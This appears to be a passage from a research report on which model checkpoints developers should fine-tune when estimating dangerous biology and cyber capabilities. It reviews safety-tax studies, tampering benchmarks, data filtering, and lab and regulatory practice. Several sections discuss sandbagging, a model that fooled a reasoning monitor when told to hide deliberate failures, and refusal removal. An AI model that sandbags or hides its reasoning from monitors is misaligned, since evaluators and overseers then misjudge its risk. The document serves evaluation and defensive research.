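Defenders of helpful-only testing can accept all these defects and still argue that testing the released model is worse. An evaluator learns far more from a helpful-only model that refuses a tenth of the questions than from a released model that refuses most of them. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version did the tasks, and Anthropic could see that it was still well below the skill level needed.

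Refusals can also change which of two models scores higher, as the ABC-Bench results showed. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on a molecular biology test that SecureBio ran. It did better on the rest than a pre-release OpenAI model, which refused nothing and scored 56.2%, but it would have scored lower than that model if its refusals had been counted as failures.

The reply is convincing about refusals but weaker about sandbagging. Refusals are visible in the transcript, so a reader who sees a refusal rate of 50% knows not to trust the score. When a model sandbags, its deliberate wrong answers look like any other wrong answers. The label "helpful-only" may make this worse by leading readers to assume that nothing is holding the model back.

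The simplest way for a developer to earn that trust is to report the helpful-only model's compliance rate on the capability test itself, since Jinx complied with every request in one test but refused some in another.

Another check is to compare the helpful-only and safety-trained models on questions that neither refuses. The helpful-only model should score about as well as the safety-trained one. If it does clearly worse, either anti-refusal training has damaged it or it is holding back, and either way its score on the dangerous questions is probably too low as well. Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison with GPQA. Harmless questions from the same field as the dangerous ones would be more informative, since a model might hold back only in one field, such as biology.

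Evaluators can also read the transcripts for signs of deliberate failure, or sandbagging. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an Anthropic check in which another model graded 1,000 transcripts. Reading can work, since helpful-only Opus 4.5 revealed its sandbagging in its written reasoning. But Anthropic found that the reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than the ordinary version that it might be in a test, even though Anthropic believed both recognised tests about equally often. Finding no signs of sandbagging in such a model's reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that it tried its best than it would be for an ordinary model.

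Fine-tuning on a few good solutions can also expose sandbagging. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, because so few examples can't teach much biology.

The most direct check is to make the attacker's model and compare it with the helpful-only one. A developer could give the released weights to a separate team without access to the developer's private data or training software, have that team remove the refusals, and run the same capability tests on both models before and after domain fine-tuning. The existing work on gpt-oss comes close but doesn't provide this comparison, because OpenAI removed the refusals from the 120-billion-parameter model and Zhao and Dong removed them from the 20-billion-parameter one.

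## When is the base checkpoint a better starting point?

The base checkpoint is rarely the better starting point for estimating what people could do with a released model. It hasn't been trained to refuse or lost any ability to safety training, but it lacks the reasoning and tool skills that people get when they download a finished assistant. It makes more sense when a developer wants to add a large amount of missing knowledge and can repeat post-training afterwards.

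### What safety training can cost

Researchers use the terms "alignment tax" and "safety tax" for ability that a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, measures the tax by comparing scores. If *R*<sub>0</sub> is the model's reasoning score before safety training and *R*<sub>1</sub> is the score afterwards, then

*tax = max(0, R*<sub>0</sub> *− R*<sub>1</sub>*)*.

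There is no tax if a model's score stays level or rises after safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training inevitably causes, which assumes a loss before anyone has measured one. However, earlier work cited in the survey did find that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

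Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report the clearest measurements for reasoning models in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen that other researchers had trained to reason at length, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set of examples paired harmful questions with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal, and the other contained long reasoning about them. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

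| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training lowered the model's test scores by about 31 points when the training examples were short refusals and 7 points when they included long reasoning. The short refusals may have lowered scores more because they taught the model to stop thinking early, and it had done well on these tests by thinking at length.

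When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model called LIMO, the long-reasoning data lowered its score on GPQA, the science test, from 49.5% to 41.4% without making it any safer. A model derived from DeepSeek lost only one point. The long-reasoning data had come from a DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data lowers a model's scores less when it resembles what the model would have written anyway.

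Other researchers have reported different results. The creators of the long-reasoning data had found that it improved reasoning on some tests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better trade-off, and a method that reduces the tax by freezing the weights most important for reasoning. The size of the tax evidently depends on how the safety training is done. Huang and colleagues added it as a separate last stage, whereas many companies mix it with other training. A company would also probably notice a 31-point fall before releasing the model. Their figures show that a large loss is possible but are poor estimates of the loss in any particular commercial model.

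Even a large tax does not necessarily favour the base checkpoint. Suppose the base checkpoint would score *b* on a test, ordinary post-training adds *p* points and safety training removes *t*. The released model then scores *b + p − t*. A developer who starts from the base checkpoint and rebuilds *r* points' worth of post-training gets *b + r*. If domain fine-tuning adds the same amount to both, the base checkpoint is the better start only when

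*r > p − t*.

In the experiment with s1.1-32B, reasoning training added 22.6 points. Where safety training then removed 7.1 points, a developer who went back to the model from before reasoning training would have to regain 15.5 points to match the safety-trained model. Where it removed 30.9 points, the earlier model already scored higher. But that earlier model had been through instruction tuning, so a true base checkpoint would probably score lower than it did.

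A helpful-only checkpoint that never had safety training would score *b + p*, which is at least as good as the base or safety-trained checkpoint unless the developer can improve on its original post-training. A large safety tax is therefore a reason to leave out the safety data, but seldom a reason to leave out post-training altogether. An attacker who has only the released weights starts with a model that safety training has already made less capable, though fine-tuning may restore some of the lost ability.

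### The cost of rebuilding what is missing

Rebuilding post-training can take far more computing than domain fine-tuning. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took nine days, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens of biology text in about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. Even after allowing for the Olmo model being nearly five times as large, its post-training took more than a thousand times as much computing.

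A developer has already built the software, training tasks and graders for post-training, so it can repeat post-training more easily than most attackers could. If the developer skips it, the model may have knowledge of the subject but fail long tasks that need planning or tools.

Some of the missing skill is much cheaper to restore. Other researchers had given s1.1-32B its 22.6 points of reasoning ability by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, without the large-scale reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its main reasoning model. That weakens the cost argument when the questions need only written reasoning. It does little to weaken it for tasks such as searching a database, running an analysis and correcting mistakes along the way, because none of the tests Huang and colleagues used involved tools.

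### Base and post-trained models after tampering

A tampered assistant should give more useful harmful answers than a tampered base model if post-training mostly adds skills that are useful to an attacker, but less useful ones if it mostly adds refusals that are hard to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found one pattern in Llama-3 models and the other in Qwen3 models.

The researchers tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. For most combinations of model and method, they tried 40 training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail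 and persuasiveness. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective method.

The table shows the average score after deliberate tampering, as graded by a small model trained for that purpose.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
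| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The post-trained version was more harmful in every Llama pair and less harmful in every Qwen pair, but the differences are only about three points for the largest models. A second grader, GPT-4o mini, gave the same ordering, but it scored all the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters between 0.82 and 0.85. Hossain and colleagues therefore say only that there may be a difference between base and post-trained models.

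The Llama result seems to come from better answers. After tampering, the base and post-trained 8-billion-parameter models both refused about 10% of the time, but the post-trained model's answers were slightly more detailed and convincing. The difference was clearer in the smallest Llama, where the post-trained version scored 4.71 out of 5 for detail and the base version scored 4.33. That base version also refused more often, 20% of the time compared with 12%.

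Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from several of the models to see what was going wrong. Before tampering, the smallest Llama base model answered none of the ten requests and usually continued the user's text. After tampering, it answered three directly and five more after first adding to the request. The tampered 8-billion-parameter assistant answered all ten directly, while its base counterpart answered only five that way. A model that continues a question instead of answering it scores zero on an automatic test, as if it had refused.

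After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters still refused 15% of the time, compared with 9% for the base version, and its answers were less detailed and convincing. At 8 billion parameters, the two versions refused almost equally often, and the small remaining difference between them came mainly from weaker answers.

*TamperBench* doesn't establish why the two companies' post-training had opposite effects. One possible reason is that the Qwen base models had less to learn about answering requests. The tampered 4-billion-parameter base model eventually answered all ten requests in the manual check, so further assistant training could do little to improve that skill, while the refusals it added were still a hindrance. Alibaba has not disclosed enough about how it trained Qwen3 for outsiders to check this explanation.

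The results are weak evidence of how much general ability tampering normally destroys, because Hossain and colleagues discarded any setting that lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. When they removed that limit, one method cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge would be a poor basis for a capability test.

MMLU-Pro may also fail to show damage in the subject a developer wants to test, which is another reason to check the model on harmless questions from that subject. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by at least that much too. But scores on LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, did not rise and fall with MMLU-Pro scores.

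StrongREJECT also doesn't measure whether a detailed, convincing answer is correct. The Llama results are good evidence that post-training makes a tampered model better at answering requests, but weaker evidence that it would score higher on a biology test after domain fine-tuning, a comparison Hossain and colleagues did not run.

### Refusals before safety training

Base checkpoints often refuse harmful requests, although the argument for starting from one usually assumes that they don't. In the manual check of *TamperBench*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model refused four of the ten harmful requests before any tampering.

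Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found the same thing in three earlier models. They gave 100 harmful instructions, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, to Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless instructions, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

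In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat versions appeared to use the same internal pattern of activity to refuse, which suggests that post-training strengthened a tendency to refuse that the base models already had. LLaMA 1 differed in that its refusals were short and blunt, and some claimed that the model did not understand the request or could not do it.

Readers of the study questioned whether the newer models were base models in the usual sense. The report on Qwen2, the next generation, describes pre-training data that included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. The pre-training data could also have contained conversations in which ChatGPT refused requests. But these explanations don't fit LLaMA 1 well, because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT came out and the model still refused about half the requests in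 the study.

The researchers then tested Pythia 12B, whose training data is public. It refused 13% of the requests when given a plain conversational prompt. When they added a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were claims of incompetence. A refusal may simply be a likely continuation of a text about a polite assistant. One reader pointed out that the model would probably refuse less often if the text described a henchman.

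A base model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, so Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact percentages. Their automatic count could also miss less conventional refusals because it looked for common opening phrases.

These habits can also survive instruction training that contains no safety data, as they did in the base models trained only on harmless mathematics. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* adds that these models also followed instructions on other subjects, so the training had generalised. They had learned to act as assistants, which for some of them included refusing.

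So a developer that starts from a base checkpoint may still need anti-refusal training. The same study found that this training often produced more emergent misalignment in base models than in safety-trained ones. This may be because a base model has no settled character as an assistant, so examples of harmful compliance have more influence on what kind of assistant it becomes. The extra misalignment makes the model riskier to handle, especially when it has access to tools.

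### Knowledge missing from every checkpoint

Going back to the base checkpoint can't recover knowledge that the developer removed from the pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how robust this kind of removal is by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the full data. For the others, they filtered out documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second model to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents.

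They measured what the models knew with the biology questions in WMDP. They had found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these right. To reduce the effect of such tricks, they dropped the questions whose answers three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general knowledge and common sense showed no overall loss.

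The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the 305 million tokens of biology text for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the material throughout, whereas existing safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles also quickly undid such safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

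A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Another safeguard made them worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. An attacker can get the same kind of help by giving the model a web browser, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could also search without the model.

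Filtering looks much easier to undo when measured another way. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model with about 1 billion parameters after removing the most medical fifth of its pre-training text. The model needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted about 3,000 times as much text.

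Differences in measurement could explain much of this gap. To predict medical text well, a model must know the vocabulary and typical structure of medical papers, which it could learn quickly without learning many of the facts they contain, whereas WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts. The model that Glarou and Jaggi used for comparison was also small, so it may have known little medicine to begin with. Questions and tasks are the better guide for an upper-bound claim, but the quick recovery on medical text is a reason not to assume that filtered knowledge is permanently lost.

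Results may also change with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that, among models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, larger ones needed a smaller share of their pre-training compute to catch up on medical text. All these models are far smaller than the ones whose release raises serious concern.

Developers may soon have stronger ways of removing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi periodically trained a model to predict medical text badly during pre-training. The model then needed 2.1 million tokens of such text to relearn the subject, up from 100,000. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model and reports that relearning stayed slow even under targeted training. As these methods improve, a short fine-tuning run will reveal less about what a determined attacker could eventually teach the model.

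### When to add pre-training to the test

Added pre-training means training the model on large amounts of ordinary text about the dangerous subject, as in the original pre-training. It belongs in the test when the developer has removed knowledge that the dangerous task requires and a realistic attacker could find that knowledge elsewhere. If the developer didn't filter the data, a larger set of domain questions or better tools may be more useful for the same effort.

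The run in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in the model's pre-training. It would cost about $70 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the text was good, a score from such a run is a reasonable guide to what someone with a small budget could achieve, but it can't rule out that someone with 100 times as much text could achieve more.

A developer can fine-tune on much more of this text because it already has the documents that its filter rejected. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens from the main stage of pre-training, if the removed documents were of average length. Training on all of them once, at the speed of the fine-tuning run, would take roughly 4,700 chip-hours and cost about $9,400 at the same price. The cost would be much higher for a larger model, but still small compared with training one from scratch. An attacker could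 have more trouble finding and selecting the right text than paying for the computing.

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a crucial step before an open-weight release. When testing a filtered model, testers should record its score at several points as they fine-tune it on more text. If the score levels off well below the danger threshold, the developer has some evidence that more text of the same kind wouldn't raise it further. If the score is still rising when the run ends, it isn't the highest the model could reach.

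The developer should also test the model with the relevant documents in its context, since this takes little effort and can show whether the missing knowledge matters in practice. Indirect checks, such as OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, are weaker. A better one would be to train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and measure how much added text the filtered model needs to match the other.

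The base checkpoint can be most useful when the test involves added pre-training. Training a finished assistant on large amounts of raw text may damage its ability to answer questions and use tools. A developer can avoid this by training the base checkpoint on the text and then repeating post-training without the refusal data. The resulting model has the restored knowledge and the skills of a finished assistant, so it could be more capable than anything made from the released weights. An outsider with only those weights would have to train the finished assistant on the text and then repair any damage. To estimate what that person could do, the developer should also remove the released checkpoint's refusals and then train it on the text.

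## Which versions do developers test, and what do the rules ask for?

Anthropic and OpenAI use helpful-only checkpoints for some of the biology tests that a released model might refuse, and otherwise mostly test safety-trained ones. Their reports on the September 2026 models describe prompting and tools but no domain fine-tuning. Binding rules don't specify which checkpoint a developer must test. The European Union's voluntary code of practice comes closest, because it covers both fine-tuning and outside access to helpful-only models.

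### Practice in early 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what the leading developers had published about their models with and without safeguards.

- OpenAI did the most. For its reasoning model o1, it published detailed scores from before and after safety training, including results on chemical and biological tasks.
- Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but did not define the term or say how often that version refused. It published no matching results for the released models.
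- Google tested only the released version of Gemini 1.5. It said that the model refused more often than earlier ones but gave no rates.
- Meta said in one sentence that it had found no meaningful help for malicious users in Llama 3.1, without saying which version it had tested. In separate cybersecurity tests, a model that Meta described as having no guardrails kept refusing.
- DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no detailed tests of either kind.

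Google's choice to test the released version was especially weak because its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked. A customer could have trained away the refusals, so the test did not measure what customers could get from the model.

Outside evaluators had even less access. METR and the UK's AI institute mostly tested released models through the same interfaces customers use, so they could not independently check what the models could do without refusals.

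Bowen and colleagues proposed a common definition of a model without safeguards. Such a model should comply with every request it can help with and be at least as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects.

### Anthropic

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic included every snapshot's scores in its assessment, and for many dangerous capabilities it reported the highest score from any snapshot.

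Taking the highest score is cautious, and it protects against a helpful-only snapshot that happens to be weak on one test. It also favours lucky results. If *m* equally capable snapshots have a true score of *μ*, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*, the expected best score is

*μ + e<sub>m</sub>σ*,

where *e<sub>m</sub>* is about 0.56 for two snapshots, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five. With three snapshots and a typical error of three points, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. That does little harm to an upper-bound claim, but it makes the reported score a poor estimate of what any single checkpoint can do.

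For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose the checkpoint to suit the test. (Mythos 5.1 is the safety-trained model with looser filters, not the helpful-only version.)

The biology and chemistry tests cover two levels of danger, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Safety-trained snapshots tended to refuse the automated CB-1 tests and the exercises in which people tried to plan attacks with the model's help, so Anthropic took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1.

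Anthropic is inconsistent about which snapshot it tested. It states that every test in this part of its report used the final snapshot, but then describes the earlier helpful-only one. It also doesn't say which snapshot produced each CB-1 score. For example, it reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above its threshold of 0.80, but identifies the model only as "Claude Mythos 5.1".

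The uncertainty matters little at the lower level. Anthropic already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards, so a higher score would not change its decision.

It matters more at the higher level, which Anthropic concluded the model does not reach. The automated CB-2 tests did not support that conclusion by themselves, since Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold for notable capability on two of them, predicting which modified virus shells would assemble and designing RNA sequences. The conclusion rests largely on weaknesses that experts noticed when working with the model, such as few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and overconfident estimates. Most of those experts used the helpful-only snapshot.

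Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in the helpful-only snapshot than in the final model. It says it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but that the concern modestly reduces its confidence. The experts' ratings fit this suspicion, because biology specialists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than its predecessor, Mythos 5, while automated tests showed modest gains. With a small panel, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the helpful-only snapshot is weaker than the released model, testing it would underestimate the released model's capabilities.

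For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 itself with the filters off, to show the underlying model's capability and what customers with cybersecurity access would get. The result is less informative about what someone could do after stealing the weights and removing the refusals. In a separate test of coding requests, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of legitimate or ambiguous ones. Refusals should therefore have little effect on the score in a capability test that resembles ordinary security work, but could eliminate most of the points in one that resembles a criminal attack.

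Anthropic did use a helpful-only version for the same influence-campaign test it had given Opus 5. That version scored 29.5 out of 32 when told to discourage people from voting and 28.5 when told to inflame social divisions. The fully trained model refused both tasks. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the helpful-only scores were close to the test's maximum and the targets were simulated users instead of people.

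### Checking whether the model tried

Anthropic also looked for signs that its models had underperformed on purpose, or "sandbagged". For Opus 4.6, it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, it sampled 500 transcripts of the helpful-only version on the automated CB-1 tests and 300 of Mythos 5.1 on cybersecurity tests. The grader gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

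If more than 0.6% of the helpful-only transcripts had contained sandbagging that the grader could recognise, a random sample of 500 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all of it. The sample is therefore large enough to rule out frequent, obvious sandbagging, but it is evidence against hidden sandbagging only to the extent that the grader can detect it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that OpenAI probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to hide that it was underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all such questions for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

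Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags without being told to. It also doesn't show how Anthropic's grader would have performed with a different model. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best of its models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### OpenAI

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model by fine-tuning it on biology and cybersecurity. It doesn't describe doing the same with Astra, which it offers only as a service. OpenAI tested Astra with prompting and supporting software, and calls the results a lower bound because more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capabilities.

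For the High level in biology, which concerns help for novices with known threats, OpenAI ran four tests on a version that refused some questions. It also published a second score for each test, counting refusals as correct. The table gives both scores as percentages. It also gives the accuracy on attempted questions, which can be calculated from the two scores if refusals originally earned no credit.

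| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31 |
| ProtocolQA | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63.3 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

Only the Tacit Knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 questions, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. Astra would have passed the threshold if it had answered 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. That seems likely, since it got 86% of the attempted questions right, but confirming it would require testing a version that attempts the refused questions.

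Counting refusals as correct is an easy way to limit how much they could be lowering a score. On ProtocolQA, Astra stays below the threshold even with every refusal counted as correct, so refusals can't be the reason it falls short. But this adjustment doesn't cover the questions Astra answered incorrectly, and fine-tuning might improve those answers. OpenAI can therefore call the adjusted score an upper bound and still describe its tests as a lower bound on capability.

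The method becomes less useful the more a model refuses. If Astra had refused all 60 Tacit Knowledge questions, its adjusted score would have been 100% regardless of its ability. Refusals also make it harder to compare Astra with earlier models. Some of Astra's adjusted scores rose sharply, and OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training rather than greater capability.

OpenAI had a helpful-only version of Astra that could have answered the refused questions, but it doesn't report that version's scores on these four tests. OpenAI was already treating Astra as High in biology, so a more exact score would not have changed the classification.

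OpenAI did report results for the helpful-only version on its tests for the Critical level, which in biology includes helping experts create highly dangerous new threats. OpenAI says it has trained its models to refuse requests in many of these areas. The table shows its three new Critical tests, which all use unpublished laboratory data.

| What the model must predict | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's threshold |
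|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which mammals' receptors | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will arise in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly worse on the first test and slightly better on the other two. Both versions fell well short of every threshold, so the choice between them did not affect the decision. All three tests resemble ordinary data analysis more than requests for a weapon, which may be why removing refusals had so little effect. The thresholds are provisional, and OpenAI set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

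OpenAI does not mention a helpful-only version in its account of the cybersecurity tests, but Astra still reached the Critical level. In one exercise, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, without expert guidance. The target lacked some of the usual protections, so Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the browser's official release. If Astra refused anything during the tests, its real ability is higher than they showed, so the Critical classification would still be correct.

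### What outside evaluators now receive

Access has improved since Bowen and colleagues' review, at least for some evaluators. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release Astra checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI also switched off its production filters for the capability tests.

SecureBio took its knowledge scores from the pre-release checkpoint and left out refused questions, which gave Astra 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It used the helpful-only checkpoint for some longer tasks, where a refusal at any step could have ended the attempt. One of these tasks was to rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

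These choices make scores from different evaluators hard to compare. On virology troubleshooting, Astra's raw score from OpenAI is 55.8%, its score from SecureBio with refused questions excluded is 57.8%, and its adjusted score from OpenAI is 63.1%. The two organisations' checkpoints and test runs may also have differed, so refusals may not explain the whole range.

Anthropic says that outside evaluators test versions of its models with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and could read its reasoning, but METR was testing whether the model could automate AI research. A model is unlikely to refuse such work, so a helpful-only version would add less than it does in biology.

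### Google and the open-weight developers

It is harder to establish what other developers do now. Bowen and colleagues' findings about Google concern Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, and may not describe how Google tests its current models. It is also unclear which checkpoints, if any, the developers of Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 fine-tuned on dangerous subjects before releasing those models in 2026.

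The question is more pressing for those four than for Mythos or Astra, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss remains the most detailed published example of a developer fine-tuning its own model before release. The tests of Mythos 5.1 and Astra, the two most recent comparable examples here, are good evidence about models behind a company's interface. They don't show how much the scores could rise if someone stole the weights and trained them further on biology.

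### What the rules require

No binding rule in the European Union or California specifies which version of a model to fine-tune for testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but Bowen and colleagues point out that it did not explicitly call for results with and without safeguards either.

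The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that choose to sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bowen and colleagues had seen only the second draft, which asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without its safeguards.

Two parts of the final code affect the choice of checkpoint, and the first is about elicitation. Signatories must try to avoid both underestimating a model and being misled by sandbagging, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods they can use. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. If the model's weights are public, those people can fine-tune it, so a developer would find it hard to justify testing with prompts alone. If the model is available only through a filtered service, a developer could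 argue that most attackers can only write prompts, although someone who stole the weights could do much more.

The second provision covers access for independent evaluators after a model goes on the market. Signatories should give them the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists", unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Because the provision doesn't require developers to build a helpful-only version, a company without one could comply by sharing a model that still refuses harmful requests.

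The code already influences some testing. Anthropic arranges outside evaluations of its models, with and without harmlessness training, under the framework it uses to comply with the code and the Californian law.

Other guidance is voluntary. METR's guidelines on capability elicitation, first published in 2024, distinguish real failures from spurious ones, which a little more work on the model would probably fix. They class refusals as spurious, so a developer following them could not count a refusal as evidence of inability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also publish guidance on testing and managing dangerous capabilities.

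Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to go further and require developers to give approved public bodies their capability results from before and after safety training. They also wanted a shared definition of a model without safeguards. Anthropic's latest report shows why a definition would help. It says the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on "a small fraction" of harmful or ambiguous biology tasks, but gives no compliance rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much those refusals lowered the scores.

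## Which version should be fine-tuned for which claim?

To estimate what a particular attacker could do, a developer should fine-tune the checkpoint the attacker could obtain, first removing its refusals if the attacker could do so. To claim an upper bound on the model's capabilities, the developer should also fine-tune a helpful-only checkpoint made with the developer's own data and methods, and use the higher of the two scores. The base checkpoint matters mainly when the developer publishes it, or when attackers could restore knowledge the developer filtered out.

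### What the attacker can obtain

The table covers five kinds of access an attacker might have. The second column gives the version to fine-tune that should come closest to the attacker's own result, and the third gives one whose score the attacker is unlikely to beat.

| What the attacker has | Start that represents the attacker | Start for a cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| Released post-trained weights | Released checkpoint with its refusals removed | That checkpoint and a separately built helpful-only one, whichever scores higher |
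| Released base weights | Base checkpoint, with post-training that an outsider could afford | Helpful-only checkpoint with the developer's full post-training |
| A fine-tuning service | Safety-trained checkpoint, trained through the service with its filters on | Helpful-only checkpoint, trained without filters |
| Stolen weights | The most capable checkpoint the thief could reach, possibly an internal helpful-only one | Every stored checkpoint worth stealing, with refusals removed, whichever scores highest |
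| Ordinary access without fine-tuning | Safety-trained checkpoint with filters on, attacked only with prompts | Helpful-only checkpoint, fine-tuned and tested without filters |

Many developers publish a base checkpoint alongside the finished assistant. An attacker can then fine-tune either one, so the developer should test both. If the developer filtered a subject out of the pre-training data, a cautious test should also include further pre-training on that subject.

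A fine-tuning service gives customers less freedom than access to the weights would. The company chooses the training methods, and it can screen the training data and filter the fine-tuned model's output. Testing through the service shows how well those controls work, but finding out what would happen if they failed requires a test without them.

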